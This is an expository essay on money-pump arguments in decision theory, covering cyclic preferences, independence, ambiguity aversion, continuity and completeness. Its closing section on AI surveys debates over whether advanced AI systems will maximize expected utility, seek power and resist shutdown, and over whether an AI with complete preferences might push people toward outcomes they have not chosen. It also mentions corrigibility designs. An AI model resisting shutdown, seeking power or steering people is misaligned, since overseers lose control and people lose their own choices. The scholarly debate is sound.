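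Gustafsson therefore built another pump, which takes money even from someone who follows the rule. Suppose Mr. S. has a free ticket with an equal chance of each job. The head offers to let him keep it, with no further offers, for $25. If he refuses, the head will wait for the draw and then offer him an exchange for $50. He can get c if he has drawn a, a if he has drawn b, or b if he has drawn c. Mr. S. would accept any of these exchanges, provided $50 is not enough to reverse his preferences. Refusing now therefore gives him an equal chance of each job less $50, while paying now gives him the same chances less $25. He would have rejected both in favour of the free ticket, so self-regulation gives him no reason to avoid one rather than the other. He pays the $25, although he would have paid nothing if he had refused both offers.

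This pump relies on Mr. S. comparing the two lotteries by the chance each gives him of getting each job. In his earlier argument about roulette tickets, Gustafsson compared lotteries result by result. Doing so here gives the opposite ranking, because whichever job Mr. S. draws, he prefers the exchange. If he used that method, he would refuse to pay $25 and end up paying $50. Gustafsson notes that anyone who accepts both methods cannot consistently have these preferences.

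### Whether the loss proves irrationality

Rabinowicz believes that a person with cyclic preferences will lose money even with foresight, but he doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. He argues that we can assess an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences. If a person has good reasons for cyclic preferences because the options differ in several respects, the risk of losing money may not be enough to make those preferences irrational.

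He supports this with a case about belief. A man fears that someone will brainwash him into undue doubt about some claim. He puts the chance of this at one in five, and thinks it would lead him to give the claim a probability of 1/2 when he should give it 3/4. Today he pays $1 for a bet that returns $5 if the doubt sets in. He also pays $15 for a ticket that is worth $20 if the claim is true, and that will be refunded if the doubt does not set in. Both prices are fair by his own estimates. If the doubt never comes, he gets his $15 back but loses the $1 bet. If it does come, he gains $4 on the first bet, but he now thinks the ticket is worth only $10, sells it back at that price and loses $5. He is $1 worse off either way. If each bet carries a small bonus and the bookmaker will make the last offer whatever happens, the man accepts them all even if he foresees the loss, although his distrust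 of his future judgement was reasonable.

Rabinowicz acknowledges the obvious difference that Mr. S. does not expect his preferences to get worse, or to change at all. He responds with the example of a married couple who share their property. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can charge her to swap x for y, then him to swap y for z, then her again to swap z for x, although neither has cyclic preferences or does anything irrational. Rabinowicz thinks that a person at different times can resemble this couple. Control over one's future choices is useful, and people have it to different degrees, but he does not think rationality requires it.

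The comparison is not very convincing, because the couple lose money by wanting different things, while Mr. S. wants the same things at every offer. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players with conflicting aims both do worse than they could have done by cooperating. Mr. S.'s earlier and later selves have no conflicting aims, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so we would expect them to coordinate. That they don't suggests a fault in the preferences they share. But this reply doesn't answer Rabinowicz's point about grounds, and when he and Gustafsson published the upfront pump, they explicitly left open whether it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

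### The size of the loss

Burros objected in 1974 that the losses from a money pump may be negligible. Schick, though himself a critic of the argument, replied that the amount doesn't matter, because any payment for something one could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show how the loss could grow. Suppose Mr. S. would keep each of his preferences even if the option he prefers cost one cent more, however much he had to pay overall. The head first offers to let him keep a for $1,000,000.02. Each time he refuses, the head makes the next offer, starting with b for $1,000,000.01, then c for $1,000,000.00, then a for $999,999.99, and so on down to c for one cent, about 100 million offers in all. Mr. S. prefers each offer to the next, so by backward induction he accepts the first and pays over a million dollars for the job he already has. The assumption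 is strong, because a man earning $5,000 a year would probably not weigh rank against salary in the same way while facing a bill of a million dollars.

The economists Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced a "money pump index" that uses the size of the loss to measure how inconsistent someone's purchases are. They treat a purchase as evidence that the shopper prefers what she bought to anything else she could have bought for the same money or less. If her purchases form a cycle, the index is the profit a trader could make from it, divided by what she spent on the purchases in the cycle.

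Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with two baskets of goods and two sets of prices:

| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the first prices | 11 (she buys this one) | 8 |
| At the second prices | 7 | 9 (she buys this one) |

Each time, she buys one basket when she could have had the other for less, so her choices suggest that she prefers each basket to the other. A trader could buy basket 2 at the first prices and basket 1 at the second, for 8 + 7 = 15, and sell them to her for the 11 + 9 = 20 she was willing to pay. The profit is 5, and the index is 5/20, or 25 per cent.

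Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket food purchases by 494 American households. They found cycles in the purchases of 396 households, but these were mostly small. The index was around 6 per cent, or about $12.80 of an average monthly food spending of $213. With 26 observations for each household, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they averaged only over cycles of up to four purchases. Kader estimated the average over cycles of every length by random sampling and got almost the same result, 6.07 per cent against 6.10.

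Nobody took this money from the households. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders exploit such shoppers. They also could not rule out that the households were consistent and the cycles came from errors in the recorded prices, though they acknowledge that their test tends to miss real inconsistency.

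## From cyclic preferences to expected utility

Few people have preferences as plainly circular as Mr. S.'s. Economists and philosophers usually want to establish the much stronger claim that a rational person ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the sum of the numerical values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Davidson and colleagues took a step toward this in the second half of the 1955 paper by extending the argument from choice to lotteries.

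### The 1955 theorem

They began with a case in which ranking the outcomes is not enough to settle the choice. A congressman named Wright has introduced a bill to give federal money to schools that agree not to discriminate by race. He prefers the full bill (a) to the bill without that condition (b), and prefers either to no bill (c). The weaker bill is practically certain to pass, but the full bill has one chance in three. If b is halfway between a and c in value, he can assign 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c. Pressing for the full bill is then worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3, less than the 1 he gets from the weaker bill. He should press for the full bill only if the difference in value between a and b is more than twice that between b and c.

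To give such numbers a meaning, Davidson and colleagues added lotteries to the set K. They wrote h(x, y, p) for a lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise. Their axioms slightly modify those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory:

- **H1 and H2.** The ranking satisfies P1 to P3, and K contains every lottery over its members.
- **H3.** If x E y, then h(x, z, p) E h(y, z, p), so equivalent options can replace each other inside a lottery.
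- **H4.** If x P y, any lottery between x and y ranks below x and above y.
- **H5 and H6.** If x P y and y P z, some lottery between x and z is worse than y and some other is better.
- **H7 and H8.** The order in which one writes the prizes makes no difference, and a lottery within a lottery reduces to a single one by multiplying the probabilities.

According to their theorem, numbers can represent the preferences of anyone who meets these conditions. A preferred option has a higher number, equivalent options have the same number, and a lottery's number is its expected utility. The numbers are unique once a zero and a unit are chosen. Longitude works the same way, since geographers could move the zero meridian from Greenwich to Palomar without changing the distance between any two places. Davidson and his co-authors used this comparison against philosophers who rejected measuring value because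 nobody can say that one pleasure is twice another.

### Checking the lottery example

To defend the axioms, they called a pattern of preferences irrational if it makes a rational choice impossible from some set of options. Their example has a P b, b P c and c P d, together with three equivalences:

1. b E h(a, c, 1/2)
2. c E h(b, d, 1/2)
3. b E h(a, d, 3/5)

Let a be worth 1 and d be worth 0. The first two equivalences put b halfway between a and c, and c halfway between b and d, so b is worth 2/3 and c is worth 1/3. But by the third equivalence, b is worth 3/5. The lottery h(a, d, 5/8) is worth 5/8, so it is better than b by the third equivalence and worse than b by the first two. A person who held all three equivalences would therefore prefer the lottery to b and also b to the lottery.

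The step to 2/3 assumes that preferences already have the numerical values that the theorem is supposed to provide. The contradiction can instead be derived from the axioms alone. By the third equivalence, h(a, d, 3/5) can replace b in the second, which gives c E h(a, d, 3/10). Substituting that lottery for c in the first gives b E h(a, d, 13/20). Since 5/8 lies between 3/5 and 13/20, the contradiction follows. But each replacement relies on H3, one of the axioms that the example was supposed to defend.

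Someone who rejects H3 can hold all of these preferences. Suppose he gives a 3/5 chance a weight of 2/3 and a 1/2 chance a weight of 1/2, and always gives more weight to a greater chance. If a, b, c and d are worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 to him, all three equivalences hold. He prefers h(a, d, 5/8) to b and not the reverse, and he can pick a best option from any finite set of lotteries. So the example shows that his preferences violate the definition, but not that they make rational choice impossible.

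Davidson and colleagues illustrated their own doubts with a Mr. A., who is dining with a friend. He would rather pay the bill than let the friend pay, but he would much rather toss a coin for it. This violates H4, which places the coin toss between the other two options. Gustafsson discusses a similar case from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother would rather toss a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat than give it to one of them directly. Gustafsson replies that receiving the treat fairly and receiving it unfairly are different outcomes. The same reply would also work for Mr. A., but it again requires a judgement about which differences matter.

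Their other doubt was about H5 and H6, which imply that no option is infinitely worse than another, because someone might consider being eaten by a tiger infinitely worse than other options.

### A pump for independence

Gustafsson defends the axioms of expected utility one at a time, in the order completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. His money-pump argument for completeness assumes none of the other three, and each later argument assumes the axioms already defended.

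Independence requires that if x P y, then h(x, z, p) P h(y, z, p). Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way. The second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing, so she violates independence.

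An exploiter can take advantage of this by splitting her one-in-three chance of $3 million into a draw that she has a two-in-three chance of passing and then a coin toss for the money. Before the draw, he offers to leave the gamble unchanged for a small fee. If she refuses and passes the draw, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss.

She knows that she would accept the $1 million, so refusing to pay would give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying the fee, so she pays. She could have had the same chance of $3 million for free by refusing both offers, and she loses the fee however the draw and the toss turn out. Like Mr. S., she could avoid this loss by resolving to refuse the later offer, but she would then have to turn down something she prefers.

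This pump assumes neither completeness nor transitivity, but it works only if mixing reverses a preference. Expected utility also requires that mixing never turn a preference into a tie. When mixing does create a tie, Gustafsson makes x slightly worse, so that she still prefers x to y but now prefers the mixture containing y to the one containing x. Mixing then reverses her preference, so the pump applies. Breaking the tie this way requires transitivity, and completeness is needed to rule out the possibility that she cannot rank the mixtures.

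The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, although the two gambles in each pair differ only in the first two columns. Gustafsson has a money pump for them too. Suppose a coin toss will give such a person gamble 2 or gamble 3, and afterwards she can pay $2 to exchange 2 for 1, or 3 for 4. She would pay either way. But a coin toss between gambles 1 and 4 gives her the same overall chances as one between 2 and 3: 50 per cent for $1 million, 5 per cent for $5 million and 45 per cent for nothing. She can foresee that she will spend $2 for no gain, so she pays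 $1 before the toss to prevent the later offers.

### Unknown probabilities

Both of these pumps use known probabilities. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that an experimenter usually doesn't know what probabilities a person has in mind. Their Mr. C. is as willing to accept as to refuse a bet that wins 25 cents if he draws a spade and loses 5 cents if he doesn't. If he puts the chance of a spade at one in four, the gain matters three times as much to him as the loss. If he thinks spades are unlucky for him and puts the chance at one in six, the gain matters five times as much.

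In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described preferences that no assignment of probabilities can explain. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. A person averse to ambiguity would rather bet on the known urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. Red and black can't both be less likely in the unknown urn, because their probabilities in each urn add up to one.

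Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show how to exploit her. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and offers to tell her whether the colours match. If they match, it makes no difference which urn she bets on. If they don't match, there are two possibilities:

- She no longer prefers the known urn for a bet on red. She then knows in advance that her preference about red will disappear whatever she hears.
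- She still prefers the known urn for a bet on red. With different colours, red from the known urn means black from the unknown one, and the reverse. She must therefore prefer the unknown urn for a bet on black, and her preference about black will disappear whatever she hears.

Suppose the colour is red. Her bet on the known urn carries a tiny charge, so after the news she would exchange it for a bet on the unknown urn. She now prefers not to make that exchange later, so she pays a little more to avoid both the news and the offer. She could have kept her bet without paying more by listening to the news and refusing the exchange.

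The argument assumes that she ignores possibilities once she has learned that they are false, and that her preferences are transitive and complete. It does not assume independence. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a pump is evidence of irrationality only if people without the suspect preferences are safe from pumps. They refer to Gustafsson's separate money-pump arguments for completeness to address some theories that explain ambiguity aversion as an inability to rank certain options.

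### Why continuity gets only a near-pump

Continuity is the axiom that the tiger threatens. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers two candy bars to one and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. (Anyone who would cross a road to get it does not have these preferences.)

Suppose she has a lottery that gives her two bars, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of death. She would pay a fixed price to remove the risk, and the same price if the risk were one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect that price in return for almost nothing. But she does get a small reduction in risk for her money, so Gustafsson calls the argument "almost a money-pump argument". He adds the principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds.

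No ordinary money pump could replace the near-pump. Someone who cares first about avoiding the worst outcome, and looks at better outcomes only to break ties, can satisfy the other three axioms, and no series of offers will leave her with a certain loss. Gustafsson calls it fanatical to pay any finite amount for a tiny change in probability, but he grants that an infinite difference in value might justify doing so. For anyone who believes in such differences, the near-pump shows what the belief leads to but gives no independent reason to abandon it.

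### Must a rational person be able to rank everything?

Davidson and colleagues did not claim that people can compare any two things. They allowed that it might make no sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and said that P3 merely limits K to comparable options. A man might prefer taking a wife to taking a mistress, and taking a mistress to buying a yacht, but be unable to compare a wife with a yacht, in which case the three options don't belong in one ranking. This restriction makes completeness harmless, but also means the theorem may cover only parts of what a person cares about.

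Gustafsson thinks that rationality requires completeness, in the sense that a person would arrive at a ranking of any two options if she compared them. For him, she need not have already compared every pair.

Being unable to rank two things differs from ranking them equally. In an example from *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she ranked them equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make it the better option, but if she can't rank them, she may well still be unable to after the dollar is added.

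Suppose she owns the egg. She might exchange it for the album and then exchange the album for the egg less $1, without acting against any preference. But nothing compels her to make both trades. Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first, because it could leave her worse off and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg. He then uses this rule of precaution to build a pump that does compel her:

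| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep the egg | Egg less $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2. Pay $2 to keep the egg | Egg less $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3. Exchange the egg for the album | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album less $1 | Egg |

At offer 4 she might choose either way. If she refuses offer 3, she could therefore end up with the album less $1, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to the album, so she takes the album. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. If she refuses offer 1, she could therefore end up with the egg less $2, so she pays $1 at once.

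Thornley replies that she can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she refuses the first three offers, she has turned down the album, so the policy rules out the album less $1 at offer 4 and she keeps the egg for free. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that Petersen (2023) developed this idea into a formal choice rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

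The policy never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Thornley proves this by contradiction. Suppose she has turned down x, and the policy makes her reject y, which is worse than x, in favour of z, which is worse still. Then everything she could now get is worse than x, so with foresight she would not have turned x down.

Gustafsson would object that at offer 4 the album without a charge is no longer available, so having turned it down is a sunk cost. She may follow the policy, but it would not be irrational to take the album less $1 instead. He therefore thinks precaution is necessary even if she is certain that she will follow the policy.

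It is hard to accept that she should pay $1 to avoid a mistake she knows she won't make. The resolute Mr. S. has to refuse a job he prefers to the one he holds, but she only has to settle a choice her preferences leave open. The case for completeness therefore looks much weaker than the case against cycles.

If completeness fails, the full argument for expected utility fails too. But Gustafsson's money pump against cyclic preferences does not depend on completeness, and neither does his money pump against people whose preference between two options reverses when each is mixed with a third.

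### Predictions about AI

Some writers on AI safety use these arguments to predict how AI systems will behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky for the view that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility. In Thornley's reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

1. Coherence theorems show that agents who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse than another available strategy in some respect they care about, and better in none.
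2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies.
3. So they will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who accept the conclusion often add that such systems are likely to seek power and resist attempts to shut them down.

Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, like the related 1955 theorem, connects axioms to a numerical representation and contains nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments concern losses, but they restrict a person's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than some other strategy in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, but he overlooked completeness and continuity. Money pumps come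 closer to supporting the premise, but they need additional premises that may be false.

Completeness is again the hardest assumption to defend, especially when the argument is used to predict how AI systems will behave rather than as a theory of rationality. An AI system might take account of options it had turned down, even if a perfectly rational person would ignore them. If it followed Thornley's policy, it would avoid the losses while its preferences remained incomplete, so the pressure to avoid losses gives little reason to expect complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also take the policy as a reason to doubt that rationality requires completeness at all.

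The philosopher Adam Bales also concludes, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), that the argument from exploitation fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise him as saying that behaving like an expected utility maximizer can have significant drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. They add that for many utility functions, no practical amount of computation would produce choices that satisfy the axioms. But a system that only approximately maximized expected utility might still seek power.

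Another objection, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to Rohin Shah among others, is that almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function, including doing nothing. If so, the argument's conclusion may be true of every AI system without helping us predict whether any of them will be dangerous. Grace (2021) set out to defend the link between coherence and goal-directed behaviour against Shah, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that stronger predictions usually need further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions a system could have.

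If AI systems don't need complete preferences, designers may be able to use the gaps in those preferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tried to design an AI that would pursue goals and still accept correction. Thornley, writing online as EJT, argues that the institute assumed completeness because of coherence arguments, and he thinks that dropping the assumption makes such a design possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a different reason for leaving gaps. They suggest that when people haven't decided which of two outcomes is better, an AI with complete preferences might steadily push them towards one.
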